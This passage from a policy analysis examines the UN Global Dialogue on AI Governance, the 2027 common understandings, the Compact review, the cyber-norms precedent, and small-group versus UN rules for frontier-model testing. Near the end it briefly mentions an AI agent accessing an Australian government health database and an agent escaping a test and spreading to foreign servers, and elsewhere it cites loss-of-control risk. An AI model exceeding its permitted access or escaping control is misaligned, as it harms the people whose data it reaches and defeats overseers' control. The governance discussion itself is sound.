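These groups overlap in membership. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at the June summit and co-chaired the UN Dialogue ten days later. Costa Rica, which proposed the compromise on interoperability, joined at the same summit, as did Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Many governments seem to want a place in several forums while it is unclear which will matter. For these governments, the UN has to offer something that smaller groups can't, but it doesn't have to replace the other forums.

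### The case for the forum and its critics

López and Tammsaar made that case to reporters on the first day. According to the United Nations' transcript of the press briefing, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tammsaar described a fragmented landscape with pockets of knowledge in different regions and countries. He said the Dialogue could reduce that fragmentation and help the parts work together. He recalled Guterres telling the Co-Chairs that more than 100 countries had recently not been involved in AI affairs at all.

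López gave the Panel a larger role in the next stage than the resolution does. She said that the summary and the Panel's report would together form the basis for the common understandings in 2027, whereas paragraph 8 of the resolution mentions the summaries but not the report. Her reading doesn't bind her successors, but it is a helpful precedent for governments that want frontier risks in the agreed text, because the Panel's report opens with those risks and the summary's areas of convergence omit them.

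Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, defended smaller groups at the same briefing. She said countries need not wait for a structure that all 193 members accept, because progress at the UN had always needed alliances of states from different regions to go first. On this view, a small group is a problem only if it stays closed to others. The G7 has partly opened up through its Friends Group, and the institutes' network has done less to open up.

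The Center on International Cooperation sees a tension in the Co-Chairs' argument, because including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to move beyond the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence support this view. Few governments would oppose them, and none would require a frontier developer to do anything differently.

Civil society groups had asked for firmer language. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, they praised the Co-Chairs' stewardship and listed points they thought the summary should recognise. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they wanted it to include red lines, such as bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The Hiroshima code asks developers to test for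 the dangers that the last of these bans would cover. A ban would go further than a test, but it would also need a threshold for how much help from a model counts as enhancing a threat.

The groups also asked for a ban on AI that uses lethal force. That would have conflicted with the resolution, which covers only non-military AI, although Guterres had called for a ban on such weapons in his opening speech. The four areas of convergence contain no red lines.

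Other complaints were about who could take part. CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance* reports criticism that the Dialogue did not sufficiently include the perspectives of women and Indigenous peoples, paid uneven attention to human rights, and gave participants from outside government few chances to engage governments directly. Time was also short for governments. On the second afternoon, the Co-Chairs ended the ministers' segment while some delegations were still waiting to speak, and apologised to them.

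Geetha Raju, a researcher at the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology, prepared a statement on reporting AI incidents for the safety session. A colleague read it for her because she couldn't get a visa in time.

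## The agreed text due in 2027 and the review of the mandates

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea to chair it, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Unlike their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, they also have to get governments to agree on a text, the common understandings. They have six and a half months between their appointment and the session, compared with about eight for López and Tammsaar.

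### The 2027 calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office |
| By May 2027 | The Panel publishes its first comprehensive report |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation |
| No fixed date | Consultations on the common understandings |
| September 2027 | The Assembly's 82nd session opens, with the review of the Compact on its agenda |
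| September 2028 | The 82nd session ends |
| 11 February 2029 | Panel members' terms end |

Under the United Nations resolution of August 2025, the high-level review of the Compact belongs to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, while the Dialogue meets in May, during the 81st. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) also dates the review to September. In their briefing for Brookings, Tanner and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the two coincide. Governments therefore have about four months after the Dialogue to finish the common understandings in time for the review.

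The resolution sets no deadline for the consultations. Williams and Cha could try to finish before May and present the text in New York, or use the session to test ideas and finish the talks over the summer. The wording slightly favours the summer, because the Co-Chairs have to take into account "the summaries of the previous Dialogues", in the plural, and there will be only one until May. But the first summary came out two months after Geneva. If the second takes as long, it will appear in early July, leaving about two months for talks that build on it.

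The less visible decision about the review's scope could matter as much as these dates. Schoemaker (2026), who works on digital technology at the United Nations University, argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the UN's role in governing AI may depend on this decision, and that governments may make it before the new Secretary-General arrives. The Compact also covers connectivity, data and other digital subjects, so governments will have to divide their attention between these and AI. If they only check progress on existing commitments, it will be hard to add a sentence about frontier models. If they allow new commitments, the common understandings could become the first draft of an AI chapter.

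### Whether both bodies continue

Governments may also use the review to decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at that point. This wording doesn't require the Assembly to decide, and it isn't clear what would happen to the mandates if it didn't.

Tanner and colleagues report that participants at the Brookings meeting in July thought the Panel had a three-year remit but the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. On its page about the Dialogue, the UN calls it a "recurring annual mechanism". The resolution supports the UN's reading, because paragraph 5 provides for a meeting every year with no end date, and only the list of venues stops at 2027. Still, a third Dialogue would need a host event in Geneva, new Co-Chairs and money. Camelli and de Mooij note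 that the UN gave the process no new funds from its regular budget. Governments could therefore let the Dialogue lapse if they stopped paying for it.

The Panel would face difficulty later, because its members' terms run for about 17 months after the 82nd session opens. If the Assembly renews the mandate, the Secretary-General can search for candidates in 2028 and have a new group ready when the current one leaves. If the Assembly decides nothing, the members can serve out their terms, but it becomes uncertain whether they will be replaced, since paragraph 3 asks the Secretary-General for one open call and one list of 40. The Assembly could also end the Panel early or change its task, because it created the Panel and the resolution does not guarantee members their full three years.

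The Panel's next report comes out only months before governments may decide whether to keep the Panel, and a blunt passage about developers that withhold test data could annoy the governments that host them. But the 82nd session lasts until September 2028, so governments that wanted more evidence of the Panel's value could wait for its 2028 report.

Support for continuing looks broad. According to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 submissions before Geneva asked for the process to continue. Only two governments voted against the Panel's members in February 2026. The United States couldn't block a renewal by itself if the Assembly voted. But governments usually want a review like this to end in consensus, so the United States could, for example, accept a renewed Panel in return for weaker language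 on frontier models.

### What the United States, China and the Group of 77 want

Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control.

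At that meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His government had already argued in August 2025 that states did not need to agree on common understandings. The United States may therefore object to the text as a whole, whatever it contains about frontier models.

China wants a larger role for the UN but gives priority to other subjects. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), issued in Shanghai in July, called for "giving prominence to international cooperation on AI capacity-building" and for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power". The statement doesn't commit the delegations from more than 100 countries and organisations that attended, but it is a good guide to what China, as host,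 wanted.

Members of the Group of 77 can focus on training, finance and technology transfer and still care about safety. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, reports that governments agree AI poses risks but that their views of those risks differ greatly, particularly between developed and developing countries. A text that treated the ability to test models as a form of capacity could satisfy both groups.

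### One sentence on its way through the talks

Suppose a government wants the common understandings to cover independent testing of frontier models. The table shows how its proposed sentence might change over the five stages. The wording is hypothetical, but the changes reflect positions governments have taken publicly.

| Stage | Who can stop or weaken it | Wording that might survive |
|---|---|---|
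| Submission | Nobody | "Developers should let independent evaluators test frontier AI models before release, using the methods of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and should withhold any model that exceeds its risk threshold." |
| Co-Chairs' draft | Williams and Cha | "Independent evaluators should test the most capable AI models before release, using comparable methods." |
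| States' amendments | Any government | "States encourage voluntary independent testing of advanced AI models before release, as appropriate, and support for developing countries to build testing capacity." |
| Agreement | Any government that refuses to join a consensus | "States recognise the value of testing advanced AI models, including by independent evaluators where appropriate, and of building testing capacity in developing countries." |
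| Use in the review | Negotiators of the review and, in a vote, a majority | "We take note of the common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance." |

The first stage is open to almost everyone. The UN invites written submissions before each Dialogue, and the OECD (2026) filed one before Geneva, offering to help make different governance approaches compatible. The UN also lists the G7, the G20 and the OECD among the initiatives on which the Dialogue builds, so a submission about methods developed by such groups would fit. But if the Co-Chairs receive as many submissions as last time, they can't use most of them. A proposed sentence is more likely to be adopted if a government sponsors it, because only governments can defend it in the negotiations. Germany, which is planning its own testing institute, or Costa Rica, which has already proposed shared test methods, would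 be a stronger sponsor than a nonprofit such as METR.

Williams and Cha then decide what goes into the draft. Cha's country, South Korea, hosted the summit where companies made the Seoul commitments, and it belongs to the network of safety institutes. Williams's country, Saint Kitts and Nevis, belongs to the Group of 77. Between them they know both sides of the argument, but Cha has a reason to be cautious, since naming the network in the draft could look like an attempt to promote a body his own country belongs to. He could keep the method in the draft without naming the network.

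The Co-Chairs could cite UN sources for the idea itself. Guterres asked for common ways to verify frontier systems in July, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI repeated the request in the safety session, according to a United Nations transcript. The Panel has also reported that developers design most safety tests of their own models. The promise to withhold a dangerous model would probably disappear at this stage, because companies made it at Seoul and many governments have never discussed it.

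Governments can amend anything in the draft. The United States would probably ask to add the word "voluntary", in line with its view that companies should decide how they cooperate with governments. Developing countries would ask for help with equipment, staff and access to models. Russia might want a reminder that the text covers only non-military AI. None of these changes is unreasonable by itself.

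The Co-Chairs will probably seek consensus, which is the usual practice in such talks, though the resolution doesn't set a procedure. Near the end, UN negotiators often use a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a final text that stands unless a government objects before a deadline. One objection reopens the talks. A government can also let a text through and dissociate itself from part of it, as the United States did in August 2025. If it did so again over the sentence on testing, the sentence would survive but carry less weight, because most leading frontier developers are American. If the talks failed, Williams and Cha could still publish the wording under their own names, but it would reach only level 3 on the five-level scale, a record in a summary.

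By the last stage, the text may refer only to the whole document, without repeating the sentence. The verb in that reference matters, because the General Assembly specified in a 2001 decision that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Endorses" would be much stronger. The review's negotiators could also copy the sentence into their own text, which the Assembly would then adopt. This would give the sentence more authority than the common understandings could.

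Even the weakest version would count as level 4, since states would have agreed that testing by independent evaluators has value. A regulator in a country outside the clubs could cite it when asking a developer for test results. But the sentence would no longer mention thresholds or testing before release. If supporters can keep only one phrase, they should probably choose "before release", because testing after release can't protect anyone from what a model does in its first weeks, while governments can work out later which methods are comparable.

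### The precedent of the cyber norms

Governments have brought a small group's text into a universal UN agreement before. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one of them, states shouldn't intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate their obligations under international law. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 without a vote, welcoming the experts' work and calling on all members to be guided by their report.

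The process split after a new expert group failed to reach consensus in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations. In 2018 the Assembly voted to create two rival groups, another small expert group proposed by the United States and an open-ended working group proposed by Russia, which every UN member could join. Russia's resolution reworked the norms into a list of 13, and the United States and its allies voted against it. Nevertheless, in March 2021 the open-ended group adopted a consensus report that reaffirmed the 2015 resolution and its original 11 norms. The group's chair collected the proposals that lacked consensus in a separate summary, issued under his own responsibility.

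Countries with no seat in the small group later accepted its text almost unchanged, which is encouraging for supporters of the clubs' work. These countries could have rewritten the norms but kept them, because reopening the list would have put every item at risk. Williams and Cha could also follow the chair's example of writing a separate summary. They have to write one anyway, so they could put the dispute over risk thresholds there and limit the common understandings to points that everyone accepts.

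However, the small group of 2015 was very different from the G7 or the network of safety institutes. The General Assembly had asked for it, the Secretary-General had appointed its members from every region, and Russia and China had helped write the norms. Pakistan, which told the Geneva meeting that a few states and firms were exporting their standards, had an expert in the group. Among the texts produced by the summits, the G7 and the institutes, the Bletchley Declaration comes closest to the 2015 norms because the United States and China both joined it, but the UK decided whom to invite.

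The cyber norms were also promises by governments about their own conduct, whereas a rule on testing frontier models concerns what companies do, and a government that accepts it still has to persuade or compel them to comply. Agreement on the norms did not guarantee good behaviour either. In 2017, two years after Russia's expert had accepted them, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and crippled companies around the world. The American and British governments attributed it to Russia's military.

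Six years also passed before the open group reaffirmed the experts' report. Test methods for AI would be obsolete after that long, but a general principle, such as the value of independent testing, would last longer. The precedent is therefore more useful for a short statement of principle than for the safety institutes' detailed guidance.

The Assembly could follow the 2015 model more closely by asking a small group of government experts from the United States, China and several developing countries, among others, to draft principles for testing frontier models. It could decide this in the review of the Compact. The United States would probably resist any new UN mandate on AI, although it preferred a small expert group in 2018.

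### Proposals for the second Dialogue

Published proposals differ most in how much they ask governments to settle at once. In January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij proposed spreading work on their roadmap over the first two Dialogues. One annex would cover testing frontier models, and another would cover access to infrastructure, with regional hubs, shared computing power, multilingual datasets and possibly a voluntary trust fund. Another annex would set minimum disclosure standards and provide templates for governments to recognise one another's rules. This design has the advantage of letting governments bargain across subjects. For example, a government that cared little about frontier testing might accept it to get the computing power.

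But a package this large would take a long time to negotiate, and any government that disliked one annex could hold up the rest. After Geneva, governments had only a Co-Chairs' summary to work from, which noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Agreeing on six annexes by September 2027 looks unrealistic. Writing for the Center on International Cooperation in November, de Mooij suggested that the new Co-Chairs could use the Panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the second Dialogue. This more manageable step would bring the Panel's findings into the talks, and it needs no new mandate.

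Civil society groups want firmer commitments. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, writing for the Global Network Initiative, would separate questions that still need debate from harms that researchers have already documented. For documented harms, they want governments to set clear expectations of frontier companies, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They also want regional meetings with a lasting mandate and resources, so that more of the agenda comes from places where people use the systems.

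They accept that the UN lacks the legal authority to enforce such rules, so their suggestion about procurement is more promising than the one about mandatory disclosure. A health ministry doesn't need a treaty to refuse to buy a model that lacks an independent test report. If several ministries set the same requirement, developers would have a commercial reason to meet it. The common understandings could provide the shared wording.

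The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva just after the first Dialogue discussed commitments that governments could advance before May 2027, from red lines to "a principle of controllability". This principle is another candidate, and governments might accept it readily because few would defend AI that nobody can control. They would then need a test for whether a developer meets it, and the Panel and the International AI Safety Report define loss of control differently.

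Guterres made the most ambitious proposal on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he more cautiously called on states "to begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Starting talks within a year is feasible, but finishing them would be much harder, especially as Guterres leaves office at the end of December and his successor has made no such promise.

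His other suggestions would fit the common understandings better. They included comparable assessments, common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and more capacity for countries to test AI in local contexts, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Costa Rica put forward a similar list in Geneva. Guterres said a UN-supported AI capacity-building network already had 27 centres in five regions. Those centres could teach evaluators to adapt existing tests to local languages without waiting for a framework.

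### The case for keeping frontier rules in small groups

The worked example supports the critics' best argument against the UN route, which is that if 193 governments would reduce a duty to test models and withhold dangerous ones to a sentence about the value of testing, it may be better not to ask them. Even the Center on International Cooperation, which supports the UN process, sees a risk that the text will settle at the lowest common denominator. A weak text could also do damage, because a company under pressure to honour its Seoul commitments could answer that it already follows what the UN has agreed.

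Small groups may also have more leverage. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, dpa-AFX reported. If the European Union adopted such a condition, a developer that rejected the principles would lose access to several hundred million customers, whereas the common understandings will carry no comparable penalty.

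The US–China channel is the most extreme example of this logic. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to Panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. The two governments could therefore agree on limits covering about 90 per cent of that computing power without a UN vote.

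In an emergency, a direct line between Washington and Beijing is more useful than an annual meeting. The two governments can also share details that they would never put in a public submission. If the channel works well, they will have less reason to work on a UN text. But the Center on International Cooperation describes the deal as narrow and suggests that efforts of this kind might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes. The deal covers incidents, and an agreement to report an accident doesn't oblige anyone to test a model beforehand.

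Other countries also have a stake. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia belongs to the network of safety institutes and has close ties with Washington, but it has no part in a bilateral channel between the US and China. A country without such ties would be in a weaker position, even if an agent accessed its hospital records.

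Schoemaker's longer-term objection is that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, and everyone else has to adapt. Early advantages accumulate, so a standard may win only because it came first. A test method written for English-language models in data centres could become the world's default before anyone has tried it in Amharic. Market access makes this problem worse, because Saint Kitts and Nevis can't threaten to close a large market the way France can.

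Limiting commitments to a small group hasn't made them strong, either. Companies wrote the Seoul commitments without needing 193 governments to agree, and several signatories still published no safety policy. Companies could use a weaker UN text as an excuse to do less, but governments can reduce that risk with a clause stating that the common understandings don't replace stricter commitments made elsewhere. Such a clause should be easier to agree on than a threshold because it adds no new obligations.

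The choice between small groups and the UN also depends on the type of rule. A few laboratories can write a test method and revise it every few months. Cross-border incident reporting works better when more countries take part, because an agent that escapes a test in California may turn up on servers in any country. The United States and China could start by telling other UN members which kinds of incident they report to each other, without disclosing the incidents. Williams and Cha could then present that list to the other governments as a first draft of common categories.
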